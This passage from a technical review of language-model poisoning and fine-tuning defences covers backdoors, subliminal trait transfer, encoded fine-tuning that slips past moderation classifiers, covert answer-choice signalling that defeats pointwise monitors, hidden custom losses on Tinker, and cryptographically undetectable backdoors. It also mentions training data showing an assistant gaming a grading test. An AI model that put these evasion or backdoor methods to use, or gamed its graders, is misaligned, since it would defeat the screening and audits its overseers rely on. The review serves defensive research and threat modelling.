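Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the original model's resistance to linking the trait with the task or with the trigger. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. When q = 1, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. With 100 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 0.06, however much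 clean data the owner adds. In the experiments, the attack also needed at least about 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones.

The effect was weaker for a harmful trait. The harmful examples showed an assistant gaming a grading test when instructed to. Trained on those alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the same instructions, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. The language experiments covered only two small models, and the regression does not explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without clean data.

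The insurer could therefore fine-tune a trial model on the contractor's examples alone, find nothing wrong, and still create the backdoor when it mixes them with everyone else's. It should instead test a model trained on the full mixture.

### How well the defences work

A provenance record lists who supplied each example, when, and which model wrote it if a person didn't. For downloaded data, Carlini and colleagues proposed that the maintainer publish a hash of every item, so that users can discard anything that has changed since. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this. Checking hashes stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards many harmless items. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites resize and re-encode pictures. The check cannot detect items that were already harmful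 when the maintainer recorded them.

Provenance records let the insurer find and remove all of a contractor's work once it suspects him, though they will not stop him from submitting poisoned examples under his own name. They are more valuable for synthetic data, where reading the text may reveal nothing. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests examining the model that generated the data for unwanted traits, which the buyer can do only if it knows which model that was.

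A limit on any one source has to include a count as well as a percentage. In a file of 100,000 examples, a 1% limit allows each contributor 1,000, well above most of the thresholds reported for fine-tuning. To keep everyone below 50 in a file that size, the insurer would need more than 2,000 contributors. In a file of 1,000, it would need just over 20, which is manageable, or about 70 at the lower threshold of 15. An attacker with several accounts can get around either kind of limit. A percentage limit makes more sense against a general preference like those in *Phantom Transfer*, because clean answers from other sources dilute the preference.

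Filtering works when the poison is visible. Draganov and colleagues first tested their filters on older attacks, and a model told what to look for caught every poisoned example in four of them. On their own attack, no word-frequency filter or model judge found more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. That is barely above the rate at which similar filters flagged clean data.

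The paper counts 11 data-level defences that the attack survived, but one is a control that deletes a random 10% of the examples, so ten were real attempts to remove the poison. One of the ten was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real defender would not have. It eliminated the Stalin preference in GPT-4.1 mini but left the other three.

Paraphrasing did better than the paper's summary suggests. Draganov et al. had another model rewrite every answer and described the reductions as marginal, which is fair for GPT-4.1 on some targets. In GPT-4.1 mini, however, compared with the random-deletion control, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, of Catholicism from 66% to 32% and of Stalin from 59% to 22%. Mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing can weaken this attack, but an owner can't rely on it.

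The owner must also trust the model that does the rewriting. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* found that paraphrases written by a biased model passed on its preference whatever the text was about. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web data removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims they had planted.

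Another option is to mix data from several models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this can reduce the transfer of traits. The results on Michael suggest it could backfire if one model's examples carry a recognizable feature, such as a name or template, that the others lack. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardizing such features before combining sources, but have not tested this. The insurer could easily put every contributor's examples into the same template.

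Two defences from 2026 target subliminal learning itself. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method for identifying and blocking a hidden trait that the defender does not know in advance. The experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters and one adapter size. The method assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which is not true of a backdoor, and the paper leaves backdoors to future work. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) offers a detector for traits carried in the part of the model that turns its internal state into words. The detector separated affected from unaffected models almost perfectly in the setting tested, but it does not cover behaviour that depends on a condition in the prompt.

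Further training on clean data can remove a backdoor, particularly if the new examples contradict it. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The backdoor faded more slowly in continued pretraining. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers were enough to cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. However, the insurer would not know which behaviour to correct, as the researchers did.

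Two later studies of clean training after pretraining reached opposite results. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the comments raised the preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the backdoor triggered by an ordinary file path succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They attribute this to clean training teaching the agent to use its tools without correcting what it had learned about the trigger. Clean retraining is therefore worth doing, but it is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

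Audits of the finished model don't depend on recognizing the poison in the data. Ordinary performance tests can miss the poisoning, as Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. Asking models directly about their preferences worked better in Draganov and colleagues' tests. A judge found something wrong in every evaluation of a model with a plain preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model, and the audits performed much worse when the preference depended on a trigger. An owner who ran the training can also use an introspection adapter.

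For models that can act on a computer, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, limiting the model's permissions and asking a person to confirm risky steps. These measures can stop a harmful command even when nobody has found the trigger or the poisoned documents. They would not stop an assistant from quietly recommending the contractor's repair firm.

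## Customers who misuse a fine-tuning service

Some fine-tuning customers want a capable model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Someone planning a fraud might pay to tune a commercial model because it writes better than any model he could download. The provider has good reason to stop him. According to *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a provider that trains and serves the model is directly responsible for the model's output and may face legal liability.

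The provider keeps control of the model throughout, which allows it six checks, in this order:

| Check | What the provider looks at or changes | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is asking for access | Refuse an account, or limit tuning to known partners |
| Dataset screening | The training file | Reject the job or delete examples |
| Safety measures in training | The base model, the loss or the mix of examples | Reduce what the model learns from harmful examples |
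| Evaluation | The finished model | Refuse to deploy it |
| Monitoring | Requests and answers | Block an answer |
| Suspension | The customer's record | Close the account and withdraw the model |

There is little evidence on identity checks, because the experiments on other checks start with an attacker who already has an account. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) suggested limiting fine-tuning to trusted partners when a closed model is far more capable than the open ones. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 at the time, and has since closed its fine-tuning service to new customers. Limiting access to a short list of partners keeps out most attackers, but it also excludes most small businesses with a legitimate use for fine-tuning.

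### Screening the training file

The 2023 attack broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, which made screening the training data an obvious precaution. By 2024 OpenAI was checking each training file with a moderation classifier, a model that labels harmful text. Halawi and colleagues tested this check on GPT-4 through OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. When they submitted an openly harmful dataset, the classifier flagged 99% of it and OpenAI rejected the job.

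They then submitted a dataset with the harmful text encoded, and it passed. The resulting model complied with 99.4% of 520 dangerous requests written in the same code. It refused all of them when they were written in plain English, so it would have passed an ordinary safety evaluation too.

Newer models are better at reading such codes. GPT-4 could not decode either of the two that Halawi and colleagues used, even when given 25 examples. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could learn both codes from the training file and use them to query the fine-tuned model.

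Screening can also block honest customers. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier on HelpSteer, a public dataset used to make models more helpful, and it flagged 10.75% of the examples. They also built an attack dataset in which 1% of the examples were adversarial and the rest came from HelpSteer. The classifier flagged some of the honest examples and none of the adversarial ones. Halawi and colleagues describe a rule under which OpenAI rejected a file if even one example was flagged, which would stop anyone from training on HelpSteer. By early 2025, OpenAI's documentation had a looser rule, under which a file failed if it contained "too many" violations.

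### Attacks with no suspicious example

A pointwise monitor judges one training example, or one exchange with the finished model, at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that no monitor of this kind can stop every attack, however good its judgement. Their argument rests on two conditions:

- The provider allows some requests that contain harmful text, because the request itself is acceptable. A company that moderates a forum, for example, needs a model that can read threats and label them.
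- The model's ordinary answers vary, for instance in their wording, and the same variations turn up across many questions.

If both hold, the choice between two ordinary answers can carry a message. Suppose two people agree that "Kind regards" at the end of a letter means yes and "Best wishes" means no. Someone who inspects a letter without knowing about the agreement will find nothing wrong with it. Any trace of the signal lies in the pattern across many letters. In the attack, fine-tuning sets up the agreement between customer and model.

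When every example an attacker submits could have come from an honest customer, a monitor strict enough to flag those examples would also flag honest customers' examples.

Davies and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's service, using multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation. After fine-tuning with either of two such attacks, GPT-4o answered 98.4% of new explosives questions correctly. The team then added two monitors, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. With both running, the better attack still scored 96.7%. The two codes from Halawi and colleagues scored 16.4% and 34.4%, mostly because the monitors blocked them.

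The practical threat is smaller than these scores suggest. A choice among four options conveys only two bits of information, and the team did not test longer answers. They acknowledge that an attacker has more practical methods. Their argument also applies only to monitors that keep no memory of earlier examples.

A provider can respond by examining the dataset as a whole. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt both attacks with harmless questions and mixed 1,035 attack examples with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice ones. A GPT-5 judge removed every attack example and kept every ordinary one. But the researchers had given the judge a description of the attack and a list of what each answer stood for, which a provider would not have. The test also reveals little about how often the judge would flag an honest customer, such as the forum moderator, whose data resembled the attacker's. The result is good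 evidence that a provider can block an attack somebody has already described, but weak evidence that it can block a new one. Davies and colleagues also found that an attacker can vary the signal to make the pattern harder to spot, but they did not test this against a dataset-level check.

### Limiting what the model learns

The provider can try to limit the effect of harmful examples that get past screening. Wang and Luan divide these defences into three groups: those that prepare the base model before fine-tuning, those that alter the customer's training run, and those that repair the model afterwards.

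Most of the 2026 papers describe the attacker's upload in the same way, as a mixture:

D = (1 − p) · benign data + p · harmful data.

In a file of 1,000 examples with p = 0.2, 800 are ordinary task examples and 200 show an assistant complying with dangerous requests. The researchers tune a model on the mixture, ask it dangerous questions and report a harmful score, the percentage of answers that a moderation model labels unsafe. They also measure accuracy on the customer's task, because a defence that stops the model from learning anything would be useless.

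**Preparing the base model.** Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, start from the loss on harmful examples, L(θ). This is high in a model that refuses, and an attacker's training lowers it. They measure how far one small change to the weights could lower it:

S(θ) = L(θ) − min L(φ), over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ.

The provider trains the base model to refuse while keeping S small. If S is small, the loss is nearly flat around the current weights, so a harmful example pushes the weights only slightly in the attacker's direction.

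The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with p = 0.2 and 1,000 training examples based on school mathematics problems. Preparing the base model cut the harmful score from 23.94% without a defence to 13.02%.

**Altering the training run.** Small pushes add up over a long run, so Nguyen and colleagues also give each example a weight. They compare how likely the model is to write the customer's answer y with how likely it is to write a stock refusal:

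r = log [P(y) / P(refusal)].

An example's weight is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) over its batch (the group of examples in one training step), where τ controls how much the weights differ. In a batch of two with τ = 1, a mathematics solution with r = 2 gets a weight of 0.98 and a dangerous answer with r = −2 gets 0.02, so the model learns almost entirely from the solution.

Adding the weights lowered the harmful score to 4.44%. Preparing the base model to keep preferring refusals after a simulated attack lowered it further, to 1.24%. The accuracy of the customer's model on the mathematics problems rose from 10.90% to 15.07%.

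The method did much worse when the benign data consisted of general instructions instead of a narrow task. In a single run, the harmful score was 24.18% with these data, compared with 39.48% without a defence. The score also rose once the learning rate reached ten times its usual value, so a provider using this defence would have to cap the learning rate it offers.

An older way to alter the run is to mix in safety data. A method called Lisa alternates between the customer's examples and examples of refusals, and limits how far the weights can drift. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to the loss that acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Some heads concentrate on a single token more strongly when the answer is harmful than when it is a refusal, and the penalty discourages that difference. On average, *Surgery*'s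 harmful score was 5.46 percentage points lower than Lisa's.

Scores from different papers are not comparable, as Lisa's results show. With p = 0.1, its harmful score was 3.8% in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 14.8% in those by Liu and colleagues. In a third paper it was 1.9%. The papers used different models and moderation models, so a provider can rank defences only within one set of tests.

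**Repairing the model afterwards.** In the third paper, *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the provider starts before any tuning. It scales the weights of each layer (one stage of the model's processing) up and down by 10% or 20% and counts how often the model then refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one about killing time. These counts identify the layer that most strengthens refusals and the one that most weakens them. After the customer tunes the model, the provider trains a small recovery adapter on those two layers, using 100 dangerous prompts with safe answers.

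For each request, the provider compares the model's internal state with its states on a reference set of harmful prompts and another of benign prompts. If the state is closer on average to the harmful set, the provider turns on the adapter. Otherwise the customer gets the tuned model without the adapter.

The defence cut the average harmful score over five values of p from 11.54% to 0.08% on Llama-3.1-8B tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The score stayed near zero even when 90% of the file was harmful. Accuracy was 92.32% with the defence, 92.39% without it and 74.17% with Lisa.

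These are the best figures of the three approaches, but they depend on the routing step detecting dangerous requests. If it misses one, the customer reaches a model whose refusals have already been weakened. Requests in a private code would be much harder to detect than requests in plain language.

### What the mixture leaves out

A fine-tuning customer chooses the whole file, including p, the fraction of it that is harmful. He doesn't have to include benign data, though it may help him look honest. A mixture more naturally describes a careless customer, or an honest one with a hostile contributor. Nguyen and colleagues tested values of p only up to 0.25, so their results provide little evidence about a file that is mostly harmful.

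*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mixture as its threat model but tests only the extreme p = 1, a file of 500 harmful examples. Across three ways of preparing Llama-2-7B, refusals fell from 100% before the attack to between 20% and 50% after it. Those percentages come from ten prompts and one run per method. A second run of the method that scored 20% gave 40%, a change of 20 points when the methods differed by at most 30. The researchers acknowledge these limitations, and also that they tested neither an undefended model for comparison nor an attacker who knows the defence. This evidence is too weak to guide the choice of a defence.

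The harmful examples in all four of these papers are less varied than they seem. The attack examples and the data used to build the defence both come from BeaverTails, a public collection of dangerous questions and answers, or from enlarged versions of it. The individual examples differ, but the defender has in effect seen the attacker's style in advance, whereas a real attacker could write in another style or in code.

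How long a customer trains the model can also affect whether a defence holds. Most tests stop after a fixed amount of training, but a customer can pay for more. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some existing defences failed by the fifth epoch when the attacker kept training.

The largest omission is data that contains nothing harmful. *GradShield* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that as few as 100 unusual examples, picked from benign datasets, can damage a model's safety training. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found that training on data harmless in both content and apparent purpose weakened refusals in four OpenAI models, with attack success rates of 55% to 82%.

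In the mixture model, such a file has p = 0, which the defence papers label "clean" and use as the safe baseline. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an undefended model had a harmful score of only 2.05% at p = 0. A defence that gives less weight to harmful examples cannot help, because the file contains none, and a screener that rejected the file would also have to reject honest customers with the same kind of data. The provider can still catch the attack by testing the model's behaviour after training.

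Screening improves against attacks that providers have seen. Yoon and colleagues report that OpenAI consistently blocked fine-tuning jobs using an older attack on its GPT-4.1 models, which was also made of harmless data. They suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognize the attack's pattern.

### Auditing the finished model

A fixed set of dangerous questions will miss a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is written in code or contains a trigger. Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditing agent, an AI model that investigates a tuning job before deployment. The agent can read the training file, question both the original and the tuned model, run a standard set of 330 dangerous prompts, and write code. If it finds something odd in the file, such as a cipher or a repeated phrase, it can use that cipher or phrase in its questions. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

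The researchers tested it on eight attacks from earlier papers and five benign tuning jobs, all run on OpenAI models. They audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set. These are some of the results:

| Tools | Detection with no false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
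| Training file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

With all tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. However, its headline detection rate of 56.2% depends heavily on allowing a 1% false-alarm rate, which here means a single false alarm in 100 audits. A threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm would have cut the detections from about 90 of the 160 attack audits to about 10.

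One alarm in 100 audits is also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The audits weren't independent, because they repeatedly covered the same five benign jobs. Even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they used to report the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

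The benign jobs were deliberately difficult. One taught the model Kashmiri, and the tuned model sometimes failed to refuse dangerous requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Another taught it to write insecure code for educational purposes. An auditor that gives such jobs a high score has found a real weakness in a model whose owner meant no harm. Before setting a threshold, a provider should decide whether it wants to catch malicious customers or unsafe models, because that determines whether such a score counts as a false alarm.

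Repeating the audit improved detection. In one version, a supervising agent read the reports of ten separate audits and then investigated further. Using only the training file and questions to the models, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

Egler and colleagues put the cost of an audit at about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the tuning jobs in their study. The $1 figure is for the single agent that detected 20.3% of attacks, not the version with all the tools. The supervised version needs ten such audits before the supervisor starts, so it would cost more than $10 per job, which is still small compared with the average cost of tuning.

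The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, as the auditor. A current model would probably detect more. The provider could also add an introspection adapter to the agent's tools.

### How many alarms are real

Detection and false-alarm rates don't tell a provider how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how many customers are malicious. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, and audits them all with the agent's best result:

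- Of the 10 malicious jobs, it flags 56%, or about 6.
- Of the 9,990 honest jobs, it flags 1%, or about 100.

The provider gets about 106 alarms, and about 6 of them are for malicious jobs. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a job is malicious from 0.1% to about 5%. Four of the 10 malicious jobs still go through.

In general, if a share m of jobs is malicious, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

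m·d / (m·d + (1 − m)·f).

When few jobs are malicious, reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. Even if an auditor caught all 10 malicious jobs, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If detection stayed at 56% but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, 36% of alarms would be correct. For half to be correct at that detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.056%, or one benign job in 1,800.

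Five benign jobs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate that low. To be 95% confident of it, a provider would need to audit more than 5,000 different benign jobs without a false alarm. Large providers have handled that many, but academic researchers rarely have access to those jobs.

The figure of 10 in 10,000 is only an illustration, because providers don't publish how many of their customers are malicious. If the share were 1 in 100, the same auditor would be right about 36% of the time.

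With these numbers, blocking flagged jobs automatically is hard to justify, because about 100 honest customers would lose their models for every 6 attackers stopped. Sending flagged jobs to a human reviewer makes more sense. The reviewer would have 106 jobs to check instead of 10,000, and the agent's report provides specific evidence for each, such as the prompt that produced a dangerous answer.

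### Monitoring and suspension

Once the model is in use, the provider sees the customer's requests. This helps against an attack that uses harmless training data, because the customer must eventually make a dangerous request, and an ordinary filter can screen it if it is in plain language.

Encoded requests are harder to monitor. When Halawi and colleagues had the original GPT-4 check their tuned model's encoded answers, it flagged only 4.2% of them as harmful. The tuned model, which had learned the code, flagged 99.2% of its own answers. A provider could use a customer's model as its own monitor, but the customer could train it to give false reports. Halawi and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the model's internal states, which might reveal a dangerous subject whatever code the customer uses. They could not test this on GPT-4 because they did not have its weights.

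Suspension is more effective against a fine-tuning customer than against someone with a copy of the weights, because the provider can withdraw the tuned model. The customer then keeps only the answers he has already received.

A suspended attacker can try again under another name. If audits catch 56% of malicious jobs and the provider suspends an account at the first alarm, an attacker with one account gets a model past the audit 44% of the time. With three accounts that the provider can't link, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that every attack has the average detection rate. The rates varied widely among the eight attacks, and an attacker who knew the rates would choose an attack that the auditor usually misses. A provider that suspends customers therefore needs identity checks good enough to recognize them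 when they return.

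## Attackers who control the training procedure

A provider can add safety measures to a customer's training run when it writes the training code, but not when the customer does. When an honest organization lets someone else train its model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor without changing the training file.

### Tinker, where customers write the training loop

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, made Tinker generally available on 12 December that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). In place of a ready-made algorithm, as Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* explains, Tinker offers a few basic operations, which a program on the customer's own computer can call in any order:

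- **forward_backward** runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each adapter weight would affect the loss.
- **optim_step** uses the gradient to update the adapter.
- **sample** makes the partly trained model write text, which the customer can score and train on.
- Further calls save, load and export the adapter.

Thinking Machines keeps the base model on its own machines. It trains only LoRA adapters, so that many customers' runs can share the same hardware. Customers can run supervised, preference or reinforcement tuning, or use a method of their own.

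The customer can also write the loss function and keep it to himself. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes how this works. The server runs the model and returns the log-probability ℓᵢ of each target token. The customer's computer calculates the loss L, and also cᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes as ℓᵢ rises. It sends the values of cᵢ back, and the server treats them as constants and calculates the gradient of

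c₁ℓ₁ + c₂ℓ₂ + … + cₙℓₙ.

By the chain rule, this is exactly the gradient of L. The method needs 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss, but the server never receives the function.

In ordinary supervised tuning on the insurer's record about the late suitcase, every cᵢ is −1, and training makes the answer more likely. If every cᵢ is +1, training on the same record makes the answer less likely. Someone who screened only the text would see no difference. The operator receives the signs too, but positive signs are weak evidence of an attack, because preference tuning also makes rejected answers less likely.

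The operator can therefore still see the training text, the values of cᵢ, the learning rate, the adapter at each step and any text the customer samples on the service. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference page for these operations, when a loss runs on the customer's computer, any other data it uses stays on that computer. The code that scores sampled answers also stays there. The operator can't tell which version of the adapter the customer regards as finished. To audit every model that leaves the service, it would have to do so before each export.

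A closed service can protect a model's refusals by training on L + λS, where L is the customer's loss, S is a safety loss and λ sets the weight of S. Thinking Machines can't impose such a term on Tinker's customers and still deliver "the exact computation you specified", as its *Tinker Documentation* promises. The company runs the machines, so it could secretly add safety training, but this would spoil honest researchers' experiments, and an attacker could reverse it with further training. That leaves checks that don't depend on the loss: screening data, testing adapters, filtering sampled text and suspending accounts.

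### What refusing a Tinker customer achieves

Suspending a customer is also less effective on Tinker than on a closed service, because a suspended customer can run a downloaded adapter on a public copy of the base model. Customers can download the adapters they train, and Tinker's base models include open-weight families such as Qwen. Thinking Machines' own model, Inkling, is also available on Tinker, and anyone can download its full weights from Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

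The attacker can also train elsewhere. Fireworks AI documents the same training calls, and Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server with the same two main operations, for adapters or full weights. If a provider refuses him, he loses time and may have to pay for hardware if the model is very large. He also loses any adapter he hasn't yet downloaded.

Refusal by a fine-tuning service would be much more effective if the base model were not public, because an adapter is useless without the weights it modifies. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that the company first offer hosted fine-tuning, during which it could monitor use and revoke access, and release a model's weights later. A threat model for such a service should therefore list each base model and whether its weights are public.

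Thinking Machines' rules leave the company free to decide how much it checks. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 10 January, prohibit fraudulent, illegal and harmful uses. They give the company the right, but no obligation, to review customers' content, and allow it to suspend a customer immediately. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July, covers the company's own models and modified versions of them. The policy prohibits uses such as scams, malicious code and weapons capable of mass casualties, as well as removing a model's safeguards for such purposes. Neither document commits the company to screening training data or testing adapters, so a threat model shouldn't assume that it does either.

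### Training a model for an honest victim

Suppose the insurer hires a firm to fine-tune its assistant. The firm or one of its employees might be dishonest, or an outsider might have altered code in its training software. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists insiders, stolen credentials, compromised components and tampered build processes as routes to a manipulated model. It rates such attacks as moderately difficult and their consequences as high.

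Research on this threat began with image classifiers. In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who outsources training. Their *BadNets* paper described a road-sign classifier that worked normally, except that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The attacker trained the network on mislabelled pictures, so a customer who could see the training data had some chance of finding them.

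In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed that chance with an attack that changes only the code for calculating the loss. During training, the altered code makes modified copies of the victim's examples in memory. It then trains on

L = a · L(task) + b · L(backdoor),

and adjusts a and b automatically so that the model still does its real job well. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model. The insurer's training file would remain clean throughout, and screening it would reveal nothing.

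Zingg and colleagues point out that a trainer can also do damage by choosing which data the model sees or in what order. They add that publishing the data-loading code helps others spot this kind of manipulation.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor that an audit is, for all practical purposes, certain to miss. An audit that finds no backdoor therefore doesn't prove that the model has none.

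Their theorem concerns classifiers with two possible answers, such as "pay" and "refuse" for an insurance claim. An honest trainer produces a classifier h, while a malicious trainer produces a classifier h* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any claim so that h* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h* from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

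The meaning of "undetectable" depends on what the auditor can see. A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers. In this case, undetectable means that the auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which h and h* differ. A white-box auditor can also read the weights, and undetectable then means that the auditor can do no better than guess which kind of classifier it is.

The signature construction can add a backdoor to any classifier and hide it from black-box auditors, who can only query the model. A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The attacker adds the signature check to the classifier, which then treats every input as a message that may carry a signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as before. On a claim form, the signature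 could be spread over details that nobody reads closely, such as the last digits of amounts.

Testers have almost no chance of finding a valid signature by accident. Even someone who finds the public key in the weights can't forge one, and seeing other signed claims doesn't help. But a white-box auditor might notice the signature-checking procedure, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

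**The random-feature construction** hides the backdoor from white-box auditors too, but only in a much narrower class of models. These have the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but draws the gᵢ from a distribution rigged so that, for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine by about half a period and reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign, which reverses the model's answer.

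The proof that nobody can spot the rigged numbers assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for small networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

| | Signature construction | Random-feature construction |
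|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers whose first layer is random and untrained |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a signature check | The random numbers used to set up the model |
| Auditor who can only query | Can't find a difference | Can't find a difference |
| Auditor who sees the weights | Might notice the check, but can't trigger it | Can't tell the model from a clean one |
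| Someone who sees an input before and after the change | Can't trigger the backdoor on new inputs | Can work out k and use it on any input |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard |

Neither construction proves that a language model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with the weights. The signature construction does not guarantee this kind of undetectability for any model. The random-feature construction depends on a first layer that training never changes, but language model developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-feature construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted through rigged starting weights could survive ordinary training.

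The theorem also describes the best backdoor a trainer could plant. Most attackers will use something cruder, which an audit may catch. So audits are still worth running, but an audit that finds nothing can't prove that an untrusted trainer was honest.

### What later work changed

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues applied the signature idea to a transformer, the type of network that language models use, by writing a cryptographic check directly into its weights. Zingg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, also with Draguns as lead author, in which the hidden capability itself stays encrypted until the model receives the trigger.

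*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't get this kind of protection. The labels mark whether an input should trigger the backdoor. Suppose a contractor has a secret rule for choosing triggers and needs m labelled examples to teach it to a model. A defender with m labelled examples of his own can use the same training procedure to train a model that learns the same rule. The contractor therefore can't teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

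Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the backdoor's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The result shows how much an attacker gains by controlling the training as well as the data, because a trainer can hide a secret in the random numbers or the weights. It is less useful to a defender who only suspects an attack, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which the weights don't provide. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs, and not just the labels, to the secret.

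Another response is to remove a backdoor without looking for it. The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, so a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use a stronger method, and illustrate the idea with a faulty calculator. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, pick a random number u and calculate

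P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)).

With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 5, the inner answers are 8 and 9. Their sum is 17, which is 7 modulo 10, the correct answer. The calculation uses P three times, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if P always gets 3 + 4 wrong, and doesn't require finding out which inputs are faulty.

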